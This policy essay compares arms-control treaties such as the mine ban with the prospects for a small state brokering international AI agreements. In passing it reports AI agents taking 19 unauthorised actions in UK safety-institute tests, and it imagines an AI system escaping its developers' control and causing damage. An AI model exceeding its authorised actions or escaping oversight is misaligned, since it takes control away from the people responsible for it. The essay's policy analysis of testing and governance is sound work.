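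The possessors' existing interests therefore explain who stayed out of these treaties better than they explain who joined. One reason may be that some governments were less certain of their interests than others. *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (Krause 2014) compared campaigns on weapons from landmines to nuclear arms and concluded that campaigns need strategic partners, considerable resources, an issue they can present in a new way, and high uncertainty about policy. The nuclear ban had partners and a new humanitarian argument. But the nuclear powers had relied on deterrence for decades and were not looking for a different policy, whereas in the 1990s even some retired generals doubted the value of landmines.

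### The failures that few people study

Most of this research is about treaties that states concluded. The mine ban has attracted particular attention because it was quick and popular, while a proposal that fails in committee leaves less to write about. But Borrie notes that detailed studies took many years to appear even for the chemical weapons and nuclear test bans, and that other negotiations have never had one.

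The mine and cluster munitions treaties each had a determined government, an active campaign and a long series of conferences behind them. This does not show that these features produce treaties, because the failed and stalled efforts had many of them too. Sweden and Norway were among the sponsors of the 1974 proposal. Sweden's 1961 resolution on foreign nuclear weapons passed but led to no treaty. The test ban had the support of a large majority and decades of scientific work. The effort on autonomous weapons has a committed broker and a global campaign, and until this year it had a target date from the UN Secretary-General.

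The mine and cluster munitions treaties differ from these efforts because they met two conditions. Their supporters could finish negotiating without the main possessors, and several important armies could manage without the weapons. The nuclear ban met only the first condition, and it became law without removing a warhead. Autonomous weapons may still meet the second, because few armies depend on them yet, but no government has started a negotiation that could finish without the main possessors. The NPT needed neither condition because it was a bargain and let its most powerful members keep their weapons.

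This pattern rests on only two treaties, and they were not independent. In *Changing History?*, Erickson argues that the landmine coalition brought new participants into arms control, developed new diplomatic methods and set a new standard for good policy. These changes later made it easier to conclude treaties on cluster munitions and on the arms trade. Norway deliberately copied Canada, and many of the same diplomats and campaigners took part in both processes. The second success is therefore weaker evidence for the pattern than it would be if a different group had achieved it by different means.

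Opponents learned from the mine ban too. They allowed rival talks on cluster munitions in the CCW, and the United States asked its allies in advance to boycott the nuclear ban negotiations. A method that surprised the major powers in 1997 might work less well now.

The largest group of failures is probably the initiatives that foreign ministries considered and dropped after a discouraging conversation with an ally. Nobody can count these, so any estimate of how often brokers succeed is almost certainly too high.

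### Whether a ban restrains states that never join

Supporters of prohibition treaties expect them to also influence states that have not joined. *Norms without the great powers* (Bower, 2015) examined this claim for the mine ban. Bower's later book of the same title compares the mine ban with the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. States concluded both treaties despite resistance from great powers. Bower acknowledges that critics often called such treaties utopian and counterproductive because they lacked the states with the most resources to make them work.

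Bower compared what governments did after the two treaties were negotiated, and how they defended it, with what the treaties required. He did not study the negotiations themselves. *Norm development without the great powers* (2012), the dissertation that preceded the book, describes his theory that the members of a treaty can form a "community of obligation" without the great powers, and that as its rules become the usual standard of conduct, outsiders have to respond to them as well.

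According to E-International Relations' *Review*, the book's main finding on mines is that several non-parties partly adapted to the ban and said they would support a complete ban in the future. Realist scholars, who explain state behaviour by power, would expect these states to ignore the ban. Other non-parties looked for alternative legal rules that would let them continue to use mines in some circumstances. The Rome Statute also affected non-parties, but less, and governments often failed to cooperate with the International Criminal Court.

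Bower considers three reasons for the difference. The Rome Statute asks states to change more, but he doubts that this alone explains the difference. The statute also intrudes further on sovereignty, because a court that can try a country's officials threatens a government more than losing one type of weapon does. The last reason is enforcement. Private organisations and member states can monitor a mine ban fairly cheaply, whereas a court depends on governments for its resources, which gives powerful states more ways to obstruct it.

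He then asks what would have happened if the great powers had supported the treaties from the start, and concludes that going ahead without them did no harm on balance. No one can test this directly, but it is plausible for mines, given the concessions the United States demanded at Oslo. The general conclusion is less secure because both treaties he chose had entered into force and had well over a hundred members, so the comparison does not include a ban that failed to attract members. The book also appeared in 2017, too early to cover how the nuclear powers would respond to a ban on their own weapons.

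American restraint also began before the treaties. The United States last used anti-personnel mines in any number in the 1991 Gulf War, six years before the ban. Nonproliferation eLearning (2024) treats it as a sign of stigma that the United States had not used cluster munitions since 2003, apart from one unacknowledged attack in Yemen in 2009. But the convention dates from 2008, so it cannot have caused the first five years of that restraint. Public criticism may have had some effect before there was a treaty, and the treaties may have prolonged restraint that began for other reasons.

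In July 2021 Bower and Naomi Egel argued that the mine ban had endured in American policy despite Donald Trump's changes the year before. Joe Biden's 2022 policy seemed to prove them right, but the later transfers of mines to Ukraine and the 2025 repeal of the limits do not support their argument. The record suggests that a ban can make a state that has not joined it more cautious when the state has little use for the weapon, but much less so in a major war.

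### Weapons that states hardly need

Sceptics say much the same about the members. RAND's *Is the Virtue in the Weapon or the Cause?* (2022) suggests that states may have been able to ban mines and cluster munitions because they did not expect to need them. The mine ban dates from a time when many governments were preparing for peace after the Cold War, in conditions very different from the war in Ukraine. RAND asks whether supporters of the bans would tell the Ukrainians to accept more casualties, or even defeat, to uphold them.

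Some critics go further. *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions*, by the British think tank Policy Exchange, questions whether Britain can still safely belong to the two treaties. The Spectator's *The landmine ban is handicapping Britain* supports the think tank's argument that the weapons are extremely efficient and that deterring a war is the best way to protect civilians. Sapolsky's *Obama Almost Makes the Right Decision* dismisses one-sided bans as "political theater" meant to handicap only American soldiers. His charge is hard to accept, since the mine ban binds Britain, France and Italy but not the United States.

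These criticisms are hard to reconcile. If the weapons are as effective as Policy Exchange believes, the states that destroyed them gave up something valuable, and the bans achieved more than sceptics usually admit. RAND's argument avoids this problem because it depends on what governments expected. A government that considered a weapon unnecessary in 1997 can consider it essential in 2025, and will then be less willing to ban it.

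Much of the evidence supports RAND. Every state that has left the mine ban or the cluster munitions convention borders Russia, and no country that relies on nuclear deterrence has joined the nuclear ban. Other governments also seem to partly accept the argument from need. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that at the parties' meeting in Geneva, some delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns, while others rejected any military case for mines. The meeting's final report expressed regret.

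But the military need was less obvious than the sceptics suggest. The Latvian and Finnish governments left the mine ban although their armed forces had seen little need for mines. They may have wanted to reassure voters or show resolve to Russia. *Why Europe’s withdrawal from humanitarian disarmament treaties could be a win*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, agrees that Europe must rearm quickly but warns against losing its foreign policy identity to Russia in the process.

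Norway is the hardest case for the sceptics to explain, because it also borders Russia but remains a party to both bans. Its border is much shorter than Finland's and lies in the thinly populated far north, so it may have less use for mines. It also hosted talks on both bans, which would make leaving harder to justify.

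## Whether a broker of AI agreements needs laboratories of its own

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, planned to argue in a speech in October 2026 that Britain must develop more technology itself to have a greater say in how AI shapes the future, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. A month earlier his prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told the UN General Assembly that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" of a single set of global standards for frontier AI. If a broker needs a frontier laboratory, hardly any country could do the job except the two whose laboratories an agreement would restrict.

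### Four levels of capability

Governments that want AI of their own can mean quite different things by it.

| Level | What the country has | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | Companies that train models at or near the highest current capability | United States, China |
| National model programme | Smaller or less capable models, mostly trained on American chips | France, South Korea, Japan |
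| Researchers and a public testing institute | People who can examine models that others have trained | Australia, Singapore |
| None of these | Diplomats, and perhaps a few university researchers | Costa Rica, El Salvador |

The levels overlap, since South Korea and Japan also have testing institutes and Singapore trains some regional models. The gap between the top two levels is wide. According to South Korean government figures cited by Brookings, the United States had 59 notable models in 2025, China had 35 and South Korea had eight. Brookings adds that the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones. Mistral, the leading French developer, increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers.

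Britain is hard to classify as a state with or without its own laboratories. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading laboratories, has its headquarters in London, although The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes Britain as "not home to any major AI developers". An American company has owned DeepMind since 2014. The British government can regulate what happens in the London offices, talk to the people who run them and hire their staff, but it has little say over what Google releases or to whom. Britain has some of the advantages of having a frontier laboratory, so its successes do not show what Australia or Costa Rica could achieve.

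### Standing, understanding and something to concede

The argument for needing a laboratory is that it would give a government standing with those who have the technology, an understanding of it, something of its own to concede, and access to information that developers keep private.

Standing is the weakest reason for a broker to have its own laboratories. Ireland had no nuclear industry when it proposed the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Costa Rica has no AI laboratory but helped lead the UN's talks on AI in 2025. Both worked in the General Assembly, where every state has a vote, whereas other states have no right to take part in a private negotiation between the United States and China. A modest model programme would not necessarily get a broker into such a negotiation. France already had the AI company Mistral when it hosted an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, but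 the United States and Britain still refused to sign the closing statement.

Britain's standing seems to come largely from its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 to test advanced models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly does this work. The American equivalent receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that Britain was well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines, although his company has reasons to prefer British regulation to stricter European rules.

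A broker needs technical understanding, because someone has to say which systems an agreement covers, and negotiators who cannot judge a proposed limit must take a possessor's word for it. But people can learn to test a model they did not train, much as Swedish seismologists learned to detect nuclear explosions without setting any off. In late July 2026 AISI ran 122 tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that AISI recorded 19 actions the testers had not authorised. AISI found no resulting harm outside the tests. It gathered this evidence without owning the models it tested.

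Outsiders learn less about training, such as how much computing power a given capability requires and how quickly better methods reduce that amount. Any limit on the size of training runs depends on these figures. A government would learn something about them by running a national model programme, and this is the best reason for a broker to have one. But it could gain much of the same knowledge far more cheaply by hiring people from the leading laboratories, as Britain did when it set up AISI. Such hiring is probably easier in London than in San José, because DeepMind is in London.

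The premise about concessions has more historical support. Canada and Norway could destroy their own weapons while asking others to do the same, and a state with a laboratory could similarly offer to stop training larger models. The offer would matter only if other governments cared about that laboratory. South Korea could end its programme without much effect on the race between the United States and China. A frontier laboratory would give a broker real leverage, but Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. A government that tried to compete on that scale would be very unlikely to do so just to have something to concede.

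The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the writer Tom Ough, who thinks Britain could gain leverage by building on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and by greatly expanding its data centres. Expanding data centres is the better suggestion, because a government can refuse them electricity or make them accept inspectors, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't withhold it after release.

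Several countries without a frontier laboratory already have more bargaining power than a small model programme would give them. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan all supply the chip industry and could, for example, agree to sell only to factories and data centres that accept monitoring. American export rules limit their freedom to do this, because the rules also cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Large markets are another asset. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as one that cannot regulate a model when it is created but can influence how companies deploy it and what they must demonstrate. Costa Rica has neither asset and would have to persuade countries that have them.

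### Access to models that others own

A state without its own laboratory is most disadvantaged in getting information about AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, which the companies generally kept to until September 2026. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in spring 2026, AISI had already tested it and found it substantially more capable at cyberattacks than any earlier model. The government used the result to warn British businesses.

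On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a group of approved partners. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that the company did not give Britain's AISI the model to test, although similar American organisations had access, and that this was the first time it had left the institute out. OpenAI had let AISI test its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before. Later in September, reports emerged that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them.

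The White House reversed this in October, after Narayan lobbied for the change. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, and said AISI was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

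AISI's work therefore depends on the consent of the developers and the American government. Britain recovered its access within weeks because it is a close ally with a respected institute, and few other countries could expect the same. In a crisis, when a broker would most need to know what a model can do, the United States might be least willing to let foreigners examine it.

A British-owned laboratory would not obviously have solved this problem. Developers know their own unreleased models but not their competitors', so the government would have learned much about that laboratory's work but nothing about Mythos 5.1. DeepMind's presence in London did not prevent the loss of access either. It may have protected Britain a little, since the reports named OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, but this is weak evidence.

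Legislation could reduce the need for companies' consent. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models on the European market and fine companies that refuse. This power is stronger than a voluntary agreement, but a company can avoid it by keeping a model out of Europe. Narayan has not ruled out a legal basis for testing in Britain. But for now the government wants an international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A British law would also have been difficult to enforce in September against companies whose own government was asking them to hold back.

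Developers have good reason to be careful about whom they admit, because a tester with deep access could leak a model's weights or show others how to get around its safeguards. RUSI (2026), a British defence institute, held workshops that compared the risks of different kinds of access to closed models and proposed ways to reduce them. A broker could use work like this to ask for the least access needed to answer a particular question. The nuclear precedent suggests that a broker need not see everything itself, since the IAEA's inspectors, not Irish or Mexican diplomats, check what the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty do.

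### Scientific reports and meetings of researchers

Governments without a testing institute can use the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts wrote the second edition, according to BetaKit. The report reviews the published evidence on what advanced models can do and how well safeguards work. A small foreign ministry can quote it without employing any AI researchers. Other governments cannot easily dismiss it as one country's view, because experts from many countries contributed.

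The report cannot replace testing, though, because it relies on what laboratories and institutes choose to publish, and an annual edition is soon out of date. It also serves every broker equally. Bengio's role brings Canada some prestige but gives Canadian diplomats no knowledge that their Austrian or Kenyan colleagues lack.

In April 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from universities and companies in several countries, including the United States and China, and they agreed on a list of priorities for research on AI safety. Singapore could do this because it has good relations with both countries and chose a subject on which competitors can cooperate. Better ways of testing a model or keeping it under control may help everyone, whereas a limit on training would hurt whoever is ahead. The researchers did not speak for their governments, so the list is only a possible starting point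 for officials.

Countries can also pool their expertise. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), AISI has coordinated a ten-member international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI since December 2025. Its members include the United States, the EU, Singapore, Canada, Australia and Kenya. Kenya's membership suggests that a country can take part without a large model programme. China is not a member, which makes the network less useful for preparing an agreement that China would have to accept.

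### How ownership affects trust

A laboratory could also make a government a worse broker by giving it a commercial and strategic interest in the outcome. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the most general AI models in the EU's AI Act, and many critics attributed this to concern for the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. If a government with such a company proposed a limit on training, others would check whether its models fell just below the limit.

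The weapons cases give this objection some support, since Norway's army and the British government both defended their own cluster munitions. But the stockpiles that Norway and Canada still held did little harm to their campaigns, probably because both governments were visibly prepared to give them up. A government would probably be less willing to give up a laboratory that it regards as essential to its future or has just spent billions to create.

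Dependence can also weaken trust. Britain controls no frontier developer and needs American permission to test American models, so China may reasonably wonder how far Britain would go against Washington. Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, when Britain will hold the presidency. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four proposals, none of which caps what a laboratory may train: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and benefits for the public.

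Fear of losing access may not be the reason for starting with something mild. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that the White House planned to press G20 members not to create any new bodies to oversee AI, so even a fully independent broker might have done the same. Britain is also trying to build support outside the two superpowers. In December 2026 Narayan announced that Britain would work with India on technical standards, according to ANI's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*.

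Complete neutrality has drawbacks too. American officials might take a warning about Chinese intentions more seriously from Britain, which shares their security interests, than from a country with nothing at stake. Britain is probably better placed than Singapore to bring bad news to Washington, though Singapore is probably better placed to carry proposals between Washington and Beijing.

### How AI differs from the earlier weapons

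Surgeons had treated thousands of mine victims before Canada invited governments to sign a treaty. The worst harms people fear from advanced AI have not happened, so a broker has to persuade governments with forecasts and test results. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* doubts that AI will have a "Trinity Moment", a single shock, like the first nuclear explosion, that would make the United States and China pay attention. Some harm is already visible. Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. But criminal attacks are an argument for better defences as much as for limits on laboratories. Technical testing therefore matters more for AI than it did for mines, where hospital records were enough to begin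 a campaign.

Governments controlled nuclear arsenals and stocks of mines, but private companies develop frontier AI, so a broker can approach them as well as governments. The heads of these companies will talk to foreign leaders. Burnham has discussed the risks with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Companies can supply information, and some want rules that would also bind their competitors. However, they cannot commit their governments, and the American intervention in September showed how quickly a government can interrupt an arrangement between a company and a foreign institute.

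Rapid change is harder for a broker to handle. The UK government, in its warning to businesses, cited AISI's estimate that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. The Ottawa Process took fourteen months from invitation to signature. At the rate AISI estimated, capabilities would grow about elevenfold in that time, and a limit that looked strict at the opening conference could be irrelevant by the signing, a problem the definition of a landmine never had. An AI treaty would need a technical body with the power to revise its limits, so the parties would need expert advice for as long as the treaty lasted.

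Because AI has civilian value, nuclear energy is a closer precedent than mines. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with peaceful uses to states that gave up the bomb, and Scher and colleagues would preserve access to today's beneficial AI applications under their ban on superintelligence. A broker without a laboratory cannot provide that access itself. Leicht (2025) points out in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* that middle powers control neither the computing power nor the models that their own AI strategies require. They would have to obtain a promise of access from those who control the technology, as Mexico did in 1967 for nuclear energy.

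Leading AI also has few possessors. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts about two dozen frontier laboratories, all in the United States and China. An agreement among so few would be easier to negotiate and monitor than one among the dozens of armies that held mines, but it would leave less for a third state to do. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had no known broker when they agreed in Peru in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The small number of possessors is a bigger problem for a prohibition treaty, because almost no member of an AI ban would have a frontier model to shut down, whereas Britain and France had mines to destroy when they joined the mine ban.

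Finally, a model is easy to copy. Norway could invite witnesses to watch it destroy its shells, but deleting a model proves little if someone has kept its weights. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* finds that both governments are moving towards supporting open-weight models, which no treaty could recall once people had downloaded them. An agreement would probably have to focus on chips and large data centres, which inspectors can count. This reduces the advantage of having a laboratory, since companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea know a great deal about where chips and chipmaking equipment are sent.

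### A state without a laboratory attempts both kinds of treaty

Suppose a country of five million people has experienced diplomats and a few university AI researchers, but no laboratory or testing institute. Its government wants to stop companies from letting AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement. It first seeks a treaty banning the practice, negotiated in a standalone process where no state has a veto.

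| Step | What the country needs | Where it could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Put the subject on the agenda | Evidence that the danger is close | International AI Safety Report, the UN's scientific panel, AISI's published tests |
| Find the first supporters | A few dozen governments and an active campaign | States that led earlier bans, regional groups, campaigners such as ControlAI |
| Convene the talks | Money, a chair and a deadline | Its own foreign ministry, with partners hosting some meetings |
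| Define the forbidden activity | People who know how laboratories automate research | Former laboratory employees, universities, other countries' testing institutes |
| Verify compliance by members | Records of large data centres and chip purchases | National regulators, chip suppliers |
| Bring the treaty into force | A fixed number of ratifications, with no named states | The wording of the treaty |
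| Influence states outside it | Control over markets or supplies | The EU, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands |

Writing the definition would be the hardest technical task. Companies already use AI for much of their programming, so the text would have to say how much human involvement is enough. Negotiators in the talks on autonomous weapons have argued over a similar question for years. Former employees could explain how a laboratory works, but their knowledge would soon be out of date, and confidentiality agreements might limit what they could say. Still, the country could probably get enough outside expertise to finish a text.

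The treaty's main difficulty would be the last row of the table, because most members would have no laboratory to restrain, and the countries with useful markets or supplies would have to risk American retaliation. If they refused, the treaty would resemble the nuclear ban, which has many members but none with nuclear weapons. It might still discourage some countries from starting such research and make that research look less respectable. It would also produce a definition that a dozen or more legal teams had examined, which could help with a later agreement between the United States and China.

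The country could not start that bargain on its own. The Center for American Progress, a policy institute, argues that talks on slowing AI development need mutual self-interest more than trust, and that important groups may not engage until one of the two governments makes the subject a priority. Suppose, then, an AI system escapes its developers' control and causes serious damage in both countries, and their officials start negotiating but cannot agree on terms.

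| Step | What the country needs | Where it could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the talks | Acceptance by both governments | Its record as a host, or a joint offer with a state such as Singapore |
| Choose a subject | A danger that neither side wants to keep as a weapon | Loss of control over AI systems |
| Propose terms | Common definitions of incidents and limits | Its earlier treaty, technical standards from AISI and Chinese institutes |
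| Arrange verification | Checks that do not expose model weights | Chip counts, inspectors whom both sides accept |
| Give each side a reason to sign | Assurance that the other will also stop | The two governments, with help from chip suppliers |
| Bring in other states | Votes, and a promise of access to permitted AI | The General Assembly for votes, the two possessors for access |

The broker would need to choose the subject of its proposal carefully. Perry World House argues that the United States and China both want to keep advanced AI from acting in ways its creators did not intend, but that neither is likely to give up using it for cyberattacks or espionage. A proposal that also covered those uses would probably fail. The choice of venue matters too, because the two governments disagree about the UN's role in governing AI, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities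 for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The broker could keep the talks private and take the result to the General Assembly afterwards, as the superpowers did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Verifying an agreement between the United States and China would need institutions in both countries. According to the Asia Society, neither has a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models, and an agreement would last only if each had one that could set limits and speak for its government. A broker cannot create these bodies, but it can suggest what they should report to each other. It could also draw on *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

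The brokering country could not borrow knowledge of the unreleased models in American and Chinese laboratories. Owning a laboratory would help its experts judge what the two governments told them, but the country would still have to rely on those governments' reports or on inspectors they had agreed to admit.

The country's campaign for a ban could hurt it more in these talks than its lack of a laboratory. Mexico had led the effort for a regional nuclear ban before it proposed changes to the superpowers' treaty, but it had also called their draft largely satisfactory. A government that had spent three years describing both countries' laboratories as a threat to humanity might do better to give its text to Singapore or Switzerland and let them mediate.
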